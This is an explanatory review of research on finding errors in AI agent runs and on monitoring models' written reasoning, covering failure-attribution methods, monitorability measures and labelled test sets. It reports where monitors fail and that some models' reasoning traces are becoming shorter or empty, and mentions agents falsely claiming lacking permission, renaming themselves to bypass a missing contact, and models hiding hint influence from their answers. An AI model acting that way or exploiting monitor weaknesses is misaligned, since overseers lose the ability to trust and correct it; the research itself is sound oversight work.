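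| Source of the runs | Median steps | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, with violation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log clearly helped in two of the four groups. In the other two, the gain was about as large as the variation between repetitions. τ-bench was the only one of the three main sources with a written policy, which gives the constraint generator more material. The benefit also depends on the model that reads the log. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding the log alone raised or lowered accuracy by at most four points.

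Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but part of that comes from a better basic prompt and model set-up. On τ-bench, an adapted Who&When method scored 18.8%, their own judge scored 29.9% without constraints, and adding the violation log raised this to 42.7%. The judge alone cost about $0.05 per run, compared with $0.18 for a version that generates all its constraints at once. Generating them step by step was usually more accurate but requires more calls. Each step uses only the trace so far, so this part of AgentRx could in principle work during a run.

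Two of the wrong diagnoses show how a log of real violations can mislead. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the service was unreachable, but the log mostly contained checks on how the agent had written the query, and these pointed to the wrong type of failure. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and made plans that relied on it. A safety filter did block the agents much later, at step 51, and AgentRx identified this block as the error, although it was a consequence of the original mistake.

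### Following information from step to step

A list of violations does not show which errors caused others. DeFA, which Deng and colleagues developed at Alibaba Cloud and Beihang University, adds this by mapping how each step uses the content of earlier ones. It works in five stages:

1. It links steps that belong together by the conventions of the software, such as a tool request and its result, or an instruction and the step that carries it out.
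2. It divides a long run into segments. For each segment, the model reads the full text of that segment and summaries of all the others.
3. It adds links based on content, for example where a calculation uses a number that an earlier step retrieved.
4. It lists suspicious steps, then traces where each one got its information and whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the problem.
5. A model compares the candidates. It asks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether the run would have succeeded if it had.

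Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieved a table with the domestic ranking, in which *Demon Slayer* was tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* was just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings, but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. It therefore found five films in common instead of six, and five was the answer given at step 19.

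DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The wrong number is most visible at step 19, but that step only repeats an earlier count. The table retrieved at step 12 contains the missing film, so incomplete data didn't cause the error. The agent misread the table at step 16. If it had read the table correctly, the later steps would have given six. DeFA identifies step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators did.

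A monitor reading only step 16 would see a plausible list of ten films. It needs the table from step 12 to find the mistake and the link to step 19 to determine that the mistake mattered.

FALAT follows dependencies too, but begins by working out what a good solution should involve. A model receives the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, without any of the steps in between. Rafi and colleagues keep the steps out because a run can be consistent with its own early mistake, and a model that has read the agent's reasoning may adopt the same assumption. Only then does the monitor summarise the run and pick out suspicious steps. It gives each pair of these steps one of six labels:

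| Label | Relation of the later step to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Follow-up | It builds on the earlier step's output or assumption |
| Redundancy | It repeats the earlier step and adds nothing |
| No influence | It does not use the earlier step |
| Error shift | It introduces a new error or changes the existing one |
| Correction | It repairs the earlier error |
| Dead end | Nothing later uses the earlier step's output |

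In the film example, the link from 12 to 16 would be an error shift and the link from 16 to 19 a follow-up. FALAT discards candidates whose effects never reach the answer and keeps up to three of the rest. It tests whether correcting each one would fix the result, then generates arguments for and against the chosen candidate and the steps within two of it. It includes this last round because a model tends to keep justifying a plausible answer once it has produced one.

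Both methods improve on simpler versions of themselves. DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When runs with both of its maps and in 36.4% without them. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps and their evidence but removed the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the gain came partly from the links and not just from a better shortlist. The shortlist still limits accuracy, since it left out the labelled step in 17% of runs. Removing FALAT's independent expectation of the task lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on shorter runs but made no real difference to exact-step accuracy on longer ones. In both systems a language model infers most of the dependencies, so it can miss real links or add false ones.

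Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues estimate dependencies without asking a model to describe them. Their method, SOAP, uses the internal activations of a small open-weight model as it processes the run. Each step i first gets a score S(i) for how unusual its activations are. The software then computes

adjusted score = S(i) + γ × B(i),

where B(i) is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how much attention each of them gives to step i, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a wrong click scores 5, a failed retry scores 6 and a harmless closing step scores 1. On these invented scores alone, the retry looks worst. If the retry draws on the click nine times as heavily as the closing step does, B for the click is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, while B for the retry is 1. With γ set to 1, the click rises to 10.5 and the retry only to 7, so the method blames the click.

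### Accuracy on Who&When and TRAIL

The best results in the original 2025 Who&When study were the 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the decisive step given in the first section. Scores have risen a great deal since. The collection's shorter runs average nine steps and its longer ones 29, and most 2026 studies report the two groups separately. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer commercial models a plain prompt with no map or constraints, which makes their results a useful comparison.

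| Method and model | Exact step, shorter runs | Exact step, longer runs | Exact step, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | – |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

DeFA's 52.7% is the highest of these scores for the whole collection, and it identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs. Plain prompts come close. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report fit a test set of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, which would put GPT-5.6 Terra at about 47% overall. Some of the progress since 2025 therefore probably comes from better models, although the scores on longer runs are imprecise, since one more correct answer out of 28 adds more than three points. A structured method can still improve accuracy a lot. When Deng and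 colleagues ran several methods on the model Qwen3.8-Max, DeFA found the exact step in 50.0% of runs, binary search in 37.5% and whole-run reading in 15.8%. They did not run DeFA on the GPT and Claude models that did well with a plain prompt, so we don't know how much it would help those models.

Small models may contain more information about the error than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the step labelled as the error. On the shorter runs, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 47.6%, while the best prompt for the same model reached 14.3%. They conclude that the model's activations contain information that is missing from its answers. But the probe was trained on labelled runs, so it may instead have learned where errors usually fall in short runs of this kind.

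Results also depend on the test set. On Who&When Pro, which contains deliberately inserted errors, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, compared with 69.7% for whole-run reading with the same model. The original Who&When labels may also limit scores, since Claude, annotating independently as described in the previous section, often chose a different but defensible step.

TRAIL has a harder scoring rule, a joint score that requires both the right location and the right error type. Its 148 logs contain 841 labelled errors of more than 20 types. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18.3% on logs of web research and 5.0% on logs of software engineering, an average of about 11%. On location alone it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. Nearly every model missed all the errors in which an agent lost track of earlier context. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis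 of AI Agents* (2026) also uses TRAIL and scores location, type and the combination separately. The 11% figure is for models from the first half of 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones, given the gains on Who&When since then.

### Why early errors are hardest to place

TrajAudit was less accurate on early errors than on errors in the middle of a run. It found the exact step only 19–26% of the time, depending on the model, for errors in the first fifth of a run, and 54–57% of the time for errors between 35% and 65% of the way through. When it named the wrong step, that step came after the actual error 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

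Wang, Xie and Huo attribute this to a lack of contrast. An error in the middle of a trace has sound steps before it and faulty ones after it, so a monitor can look for the change. If an agent misunderstands the task at the start, everything that follows is consistent with the misunderstanding. The error may also exist only in a plan, in which case TrajAudit tends to choose the later step where the plan first affects the code or where its effects are most obvious.

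Later steps can also look worse than the original mistake. In a Who&When run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the following steps trying to get back and went astray again. These recovery attempts were visibly failing, although the mistake that led to them was a single ordinary click.

This weakness matters because early errors are common. In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered within the first fifth of the run, where TrajAudit did worst. The two findings come from different kinds of agent, so they can't be combined into one success rate. But errors in long Who&When runs are similarly hard to locate. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, though it still did better than the seven other methods compared.

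A late answer can still help a developer, who can read backwards from it, but it is much less useful for stopping an agent. A delay of 14.5 steps is more than a quarter of the average RootSE run of about 52 steps, and the coding agents in the previous section often passed the point of lock-in within a step or two of the error.

Some evidence suggests that the RootSE labels mark real causes. The annotators took 30 of the runs, replaced the labelled step with a corrected one and let the agent continue from there. All 30 then succeeded. This makes it unlikely that bad labels alone explain TrajAudit's late answers, though it does not prove that each label marks the earliest possible cause.

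### A monitor that knows the run failed

Most of these methods are given the information that the run failed, which a live monitor does not have. FALAT's prompt puts the agents' final answer under a heading that includes the word "WRONG". TrajAudit starts from a failed test, and DeFA, AgentRx and SOAP take failed runs as their input. Some studies also give monitors the reference answer, which a live monitor does not have either.

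Knowing that the run failed makes the task easier, because the monitor can assume there is an error to find and can use later steps to judge earlier ones. For example, DeFA's summaries show whether a later part of the run corrected a suspicious result. During the run, the monitor would have to judge that result before any correction.

The accuracy figures above therefore don't measure false alarms. A method that always names a step will name one in every sound run too, so its false-alarm rate would be 100% if users treated each answer as a flag. AgentRx's judge can answer "inconclusive", but Barke and colleagues tested it only on failures. TRAIL does not select runs by outcome, but only four of its 148 logs have no labelled error, so it offers little evidence about sound runs either.

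This is not a drawback for a developer investigating a known failure. But the same techniques need a separate test for live monitoring, on a mix of sound and faulty runs, with each verdict based only on the part of the trace produced so far.

### What human readers catch and miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find errors in written reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one image with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important premise or step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the image or text. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

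| Reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Something important missing | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% and a recall of 39% to 69%, depending on the type of error. They missed about six in ten omissions. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap, because a reader could notice that an argument is incomplete and still answer that it contains no factual or logical error.

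Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Compared with a neutral tone, confident phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%, but did not measurably change how much readers trusted the model. Readers who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. Like the human readers, language models given the same items found contradictions and inventions much more reliably than omissions. Adding a model as a second reader may therefore do little to catch the errors that people miss most. Omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning that the researchers examined from six models.

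These were short moral arguments, and the readers were not experts and were not told to go through them line by line. The results therefore cannot be treated as error rates for engineers reviewing agent runs. But agent runs also contain omissions, such as the unchecked directory in the website run.

Trained annotators are more consistent, but they work slowly. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical run, or 62.5 hours on 170 runs, and TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per log. On RootSE, two experienced developers who worked separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on the decisive step. They knew that every run had failed and had a written guideline for what to look for.

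## When an error shows in the written reasoning

An agent's reasoning may show the assumption behind its actions. In the coding run where the terminal printed "sudo: not found", the commands alone show the agent trying to create a directory in one place and later building it in another, which could be a sensible change of plan. But the agent also wrote, falsely, that it lacked permission, and a monitor can check that claim against the terminal's output.

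Reading the reasoning helps less when the agent leaves out the important point, as in the multi-agent runs where no agent mentioned the evidence against the error. It also helps little when the actions or the result are already enough to answer the monitor's question.

### The gain over actions alone

AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Reasoning is only one part of that evidence. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend measuring its uplift, the improvement it brings to a monitor that can already see the actions:

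uplift = score with actions and reasoning − score with actions alone

Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 faulty runs when it reads only the actions and observations, and 72 when it also reads the reasoning. If its false-alarm rate stays the same, reading the reasoning improves recall by 12 percentage points. If it also flags twice as many sound runs, the reasoning may only have made it more likely to flag any run, faulty or not.

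Uplift is one of five indicators that Davies and Bearman want developers to publish. They checked the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that no company reports all five, although each has been reported by at least one of them. The companies mostly use private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the figures.

Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint that cited an authority, then had a monitor judge whether the hint had changed the answer. The monitor judged correctly on a small set of cases, split evenly between changed and unchanged answers. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result is no evidence that reading the reasoning helped the monitor.

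### Available, readable, complete and faithful

Reasoning can fail a monitor in several ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

| Property | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Can the monitor see the reasoning? | The provider releases only a summary |
| Readability | Can a reader follow the text? | The text drifts into another language or gibberish |
| Completeness | Does the text contain the steps needed to reach the answer? | The main calculation is missing |
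| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | The model reached its answer by another route |

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of written reasoning, legibility and coverage. A language model grades each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on both. A trace gets 4 for legibility if the person who asked the question could understand all of it, and 4 for coverage if that person could follow it to the answer without supplying any difficult step.

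Neither the legibility score nor the coverage score measures whether the reasoning is right. If an agent clearly explained that it would rename itself Alex Turner to get around a missing contact, its trace would still be fully legible. A trace can get full marks for coverage even if parts of it contradict the answer, as long as it includes the necessary steps.

Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by deliberately damaging good traces. In one chemistry problem, they replaced the explanations with increasingly flowery language and finally with random characters. In other versions, they removed more and more of the derivation until only a statement of intent remained. The grader's scores fell, as expected. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, then answered questions from difficult benchmarks. Their reasoning averaged 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum score for legibility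 and 95% to 99% for coverage.

These averages include only questions that the model answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues excluded wrong answers because a model that finds a question too hard may write confused text, and the scores would then partly measure its ability. But a monitor that looks for mistakes mostly needs the traces from wrong answers. High coverage on correct answers doesn't establish that the trace contains the wrong step when an answer is wrong.

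Faithfulness is harder to measure because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it directly with the text. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes one that checks whether a model commits to an answer internally before it writes one. The method splits the trace into steps and, at the end of each step, applies the logit lens, which converts activations inside the network into probabilities for the next word. If the answer has a high probability but the text has not yet reached a conclusion, the text is lagging behind the computation.

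A monitor should be careful with whatever the model writes after that point, because it may look like a check on the answer when the answer could no longer change. The method has a drawback for finding errors. It tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it would reveal less about a model that was settling on a wrong one.

### Readable reasoning that a monitor misjudged

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could judge reasoning it could read in full. Three open-weight models analysed code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, which is much more than a live monitor would have.

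One piece of code reserved memory for two copies of a string, placed end to end. In C, a null character marks the end of a string. According to the analysing model, a null character in the middle of the input would make strlen, the function that measures a string's length, return too small a number. The copying functions would then write past the end of the reserved memory.

The jury unanimously accepted this argument, but it is wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as strlen. If the input is "cat", a null character and "dog", strlen counts three characters, so the program reserves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 bytes. The copying functions then write "catcat" and a closing null character, which take up exactly seven bytes. Both human reviewers rejected the analysis.

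The argument was easy to follow, but it made a false claim about how ordinary functions behave. A monitor had to know C or run the code to notice the mistake.

Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It also used "partially correct" more than twice as often as the human labellers did. For the analyses by DeepSeek-14B, it agreed with the human labels 42% of the time, whereas a jury that called everything correct would have scored 53%. When Li and colleagues made the jury quote code for each condition that a flaw required, it became too strict and accepted almost nothing.

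An independent expert who received the same material agreed with the original human labels more closely than the jury did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 compared with about 0.15. The material therefore contained information that a knowledgeable reader could use and the jury did not. More detailed reasoning helps a monitor only if information is missing from the material, while a monitor that misjudges what it already has needs more knowledge, better instructions or a way to run tests.

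The jury's poor results also don't mean that the reasoning was unfaithful. Li and colleagues altered DeepSeek-14B's activations to remove a component associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, but it gives some support to the idea that the written step corresponded to something in the model's computation.

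A monitor can also succeed without a faithful trace. In the renamed-account run, the monitor needed only the agent's statement that it was waiting for Alex Turner and the header with Mike Chen's name. The statement was false whether or not it reflected the computation behind the agent's next turn. The monitor in the authority-hint experiment also gave correct verdicts, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers.

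Faithfulness matters more when a monitor uses the reasoning to explain or predict the agent's behaviour. In the silicon simulation, for example, the agent corrected its script but never corrected the belief it had written down.

### Testing what a monitor can find out

Researchers can also test monitors directly, without settling whether the written reasoning is faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) took this approach, and other groups have adopted its tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) used six of them, which fall into three types: process, outcome-property and intervention.

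In a process test, the monitor must identify the steps a model took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the tests to a new language model, gives the example of the chain of lemmas in a proof. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must judge whether the result has a particular property. Suppose an agent writes the function from the first section, which adds up the hours on a timesheet. A process question might be whether the agent converted minutes to hours before or after adding them. This is closer to localisation, because it requires an account of how the agent worked. An outcome-property question might be whether the function gives a wrong total for shifts that run past midnight, which is closer to detection.

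An intervention test changes something about the task to change the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to identify a property of that behaviour. In the Beam report, one such property is whether the model is fabricating its answer.

The score for these tests is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. Squaring removes the root, which leaves a simple product:

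g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to the monitor from the first section, which scored four faulty and six sound runs.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

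At a threshold of 0, the monitor flags every run and scores 0. A monitor that flags no runs also scores 0, even though its accuracy would be 99% if one run in a hundred were faulty. Flagging runs at random gives an expected score of at most 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), which a monitor reaches by flagging half of them.

The product gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. Like AUROC, it doesn't account for how common errors are, so a monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms.

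Chance can also distort the results of intervention tests. In a small batch of responses, a change to the task may appear to affect a model when it has no real effect. If researchers keep only the problems where they saw an effect and score the monitor on the same responses, they will overestimate the effect. The Beam report therefore uses one set of responses to select problems and another to compute the score. It also drops a problem if the second set shows no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

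### What the answer leaves out

Many people who use a model read only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much they can miss. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a mention that a professor favoured it. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking text and the answer text separately for words connected with the hint.

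| Where the hint-related words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer text only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that searched only the answers would have found a possible source of the error in about 33% of these responses, compared with 88% for one that searched the thinking text. An outcome check would have marked them all wrong without giving a reason.

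The gap depended heavily on the model, and also on the kind of hint. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 94.7% of responses from Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% of those from Qwen3.5-27B. When the hint appealed to a professor's authority, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both texts, but when it concerned consistency with an earlier answer, 72.2% mentioned it only in the thinking text.

All of these figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The search misses paraphrases, as Young notes. It may also overcount, since its list includes common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for unrelated reasons in a thinking text thousands of tokens long. In earlier work, Young found that the choice of classifier alone could shift the measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points.

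Another limitation is that Young counts a model as influenced if it chose the suggested wrong option, though it might sometimes have chosen that option anyway. Some of the 1,236 responses that never mention the hint may therefore be ordinary mistakes. The direction of the gap is still hard to dismiss, since responses with the words only in the thinking text were more than a hundred times as common as responses with them only in the answer.

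A summary of the reasoning may not help readers much. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten problems like those in law-school admission tests, with help from a model. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary beside the answer. People who saw summaries did about as well as those who saw only the answer. The participants were solving problems rather than auditing an agent, so the study did not measure how well people find errors, but it gives no reason to assume that a summary will improve their judgement.

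### Models that need less written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues tested hard questions because they expected a model to need written reasoning to solve them. On an easy question, the model may compute the answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. Since then, models have become able to solve a wider range of questions without written reasoning.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports on AISI's tests of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These times estimate how long a student would need, not how long the models took. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable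 are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written text when the base model, the version before later training, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. If the link holds, ordinary progress in training will keep reducing the need for written reasoning, whether or not developers want that.

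A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and Wang, Low and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, relative to earlier models. The news site The Stack quotes a more specific description, in which the model's traces are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and often omit or weaken evidence that a monitor needs. OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the shift.

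Google DeepMind gives a milder account of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Davies and Bearman quote the company as calling monitoring "more challenging compared to past models", but the company also describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative.

OpenAI's findings concern evidence of misbehaviour, so they don't show how much evidence of honest mistakes has disappeared. An empty trace doesn't help a monitor detect either. If a model misreads a table and does the resulting calculation without writing it down, the monitor has no written step to check and must compare the table with what the agent does next. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the high coverage Emmons and colleagues measured in 2025 holds for current models, especially on tasks that no longer require written working.

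The log still contains the agent's actions and observations, so the loss is greatest for errors that appear only in the reasoning for a long time, such as a wrong assumption in an analysis that ends in a single report.

### Asking an agent what it believes

If an agent writes nothing about a fact, a monitor can sometimes find out what the agent believes by asking it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tries this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In the paper's opening example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop but then reasons that it still has to find one.

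The method adds a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a knife on the countertop?", to the end of the agent's history and feeds the combined text to the agent's own model. It then reads the scores, called logits, that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. The raw belief is the difference between them:

s = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The wording of a question can make one answer more likely whatever has happened in the run. To correct for this, the researchers ask the same question without the history and call the resulting difference b. The corrected belief is

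β = s − b.

A positive β means that the history has moved the model towards "yes". To compare the belief with the facts, they set y to +1 if the true answer is "yes" and to −1 if it is "no", and compute

A = y × β.

A positive A means that the belief is correct, and a larger value in either direction suggests a stronger belief.

In an invented example, the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 3.5 after the agent has seen the knife. The raw belief s is −1.5, so the model would answer "no". Without the history, it scores "yes" at 1.0 and "no" at 4.0, so b is −3.0. The corrected belief is −1.5 − (−3.0) = +1.5. The knife is there, so y is +1 and A is +1.5. The history has moved the model towards the truth, although the model would still wrongly answer "no".

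Wang, Leong and colleagues applied the method to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation. They asked each question at three points: before the agent's previous action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. At the first point, A was close to zero, so the agents had no strong belief. After acting, they held a strong, incorrect belief. The observation then moved A slightly in the right direction, but A remained negative.

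This helps explain why the agents in such runs don't mention the observation. The measured beliefs suggest that they had formed a false expectation of what their action would do and kept it after reading the result, rather than taking the result into account without writing about it. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, A became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, which suggests that the measurement captured something that affected their behaviour. The sample consisted entirely of ignored observations, so it can't show how often agents ignore them.

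A live monitor could not compute A in the same way, because it has no access to the true state. It could compare β with the latest observation instead. In the renamed-account run, it might have used the question "Is this conversation with Alex Turner?" and compared the result with the name in the header. A person or program would first have had to choose that question. One practical approach would be to base questions on the agent's next action, for example by asking about the recipient before the agent sends a message.

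The method also needs the likelihoods of individual tokens, which not every service provides. Van Deventer and colleagues had to leave the model GLM-5.2 out of one analysis because its interface did not return them for reasoning tokens. A question can also draw a model's attention to evidence it would otherwise have ignored, so the measured belief may be more accurate than the one the agent acts on. For the same reason, a monitor meant only to observe should put its questions to a copy of the history, to keep them out of the run.

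## Building test sets of labelled reasoning errors

Researchers tested most of the error-locating methods described so far only on failed runs, so the results don't measure how often the methods raise false alarms. A fair test also needs examples of sound reasoning. Some of the examples with faulty reasoning should end in a correct answer, because a monitor that only checks answers would miss those errors. People then have to label the reasoning separately from the answer, and agree on how to treat ideas that a model tried and dropped. The errors should be ones that models make on their own, unless there is a good reason to insert them.

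In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) built a test set of this kind from physics problems. They wanted to know whether giving a monitor the correct answer makes it better at checking reasoning, or only better at noticing wrong answers.

### Separate labels for the answer and the reasoning

The problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for current models. Yeadon and colleagues kept text-only physics questions that had one exact answer and took several steps to solve, and 79 passed their checks. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no deliberately inserted errors.

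Each solution received one label for its answer and another for its reasoning:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

Yeadon and colleagues call the 24 solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning the critical set. An outcome check passes all of them. One question about a mathematical model of a violin asked in part whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The AI model correctly answered "down", but gave the fall in amplitude as its reason, when the frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

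Correct answers with faulty reasoning may be more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of mathematical solutions, 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step in the easiest group of problems, compared with 51.8% in the hardest.

The 130 sound solutions are needed to identify monitors that flag nearly everything. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested, had a recall of 97.2% when it did not have the answer. It would have ranked first if the test set had contained only faulty solutions. But it also flagged 92% of the sound solutions, so its flags gave almost no information about which solutions were faulty.

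The answer key needs checking too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question on metal fatigue didn't give the maximum number of load cycles needed to answer it. The key's answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason well and still be marked wrong. The researchers dropped questions like this one and corrected the key for 14 of the 79 they kept.

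### What counts as the first error

Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They count a false claim as an error even if the solution later repairs it or never uses it, but they don't count a missing justification if the claim itself is plausible.

Labelling needs a separate rule for exploration. Trying an approach and abandoning it when it doesn't work is not in itself an error, but a step with wrong algebra during the attempt is still an error.

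The instructions to annotators include an example in which the first error is not the decisive one. The problem states that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about a displacement, and that mistake determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, the first error. Annotators therefore never have to judge which mistake mattered most, which would be harder and less reliable.

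The drawback is that many labelled errors do little harm. In the critical set, eight errors were in an abandoned line of thought or were repaired later, and seven were in side remarks. Seven more were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not affect the result. In one of these, a wrong factor whose square is 1 entered the formula twice and so cancelled out. Only two solutions, including the one about the violin, had a flaw in the argument for the answer itself. A monitor that did not flag the other 22 would do badly on this test, but a user who only wanted the answer might not mind.

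Agents have to explore more than a model solving a physics problem, because they can't know in advance what a website or file system contains. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each step one of three labels: correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. For example, a step is neutral if the agent opens a valid web address and gets a "page not found" error. The test set has 1,000 natural runs, of which 472 succeeded and 528 failed. The monitors the paper examines in detail did worst on neutral steps, often labelling them as correct. It may not be clear whether a search was useful until the agent either uses the result or ignores it.

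Test sets also differ in how they label steps that follow logically from an earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues label them wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test set of olympiad mathematics, also labels them wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), annotators stopped at the first error, so these steps have no labels. A monitor that accepts such a step because it follows from the previous one can therefore be marked wrong on one test set but not on another.

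### How far annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues labelled the solutions in two independent ways. Physicists read 174 of the 237, and two language models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

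Before the main study, six annotators tried out the instructions on 18 other solutions. The table gives the agreement between each pair of them, then the agreement between the physicists and the debating models.

| Question | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

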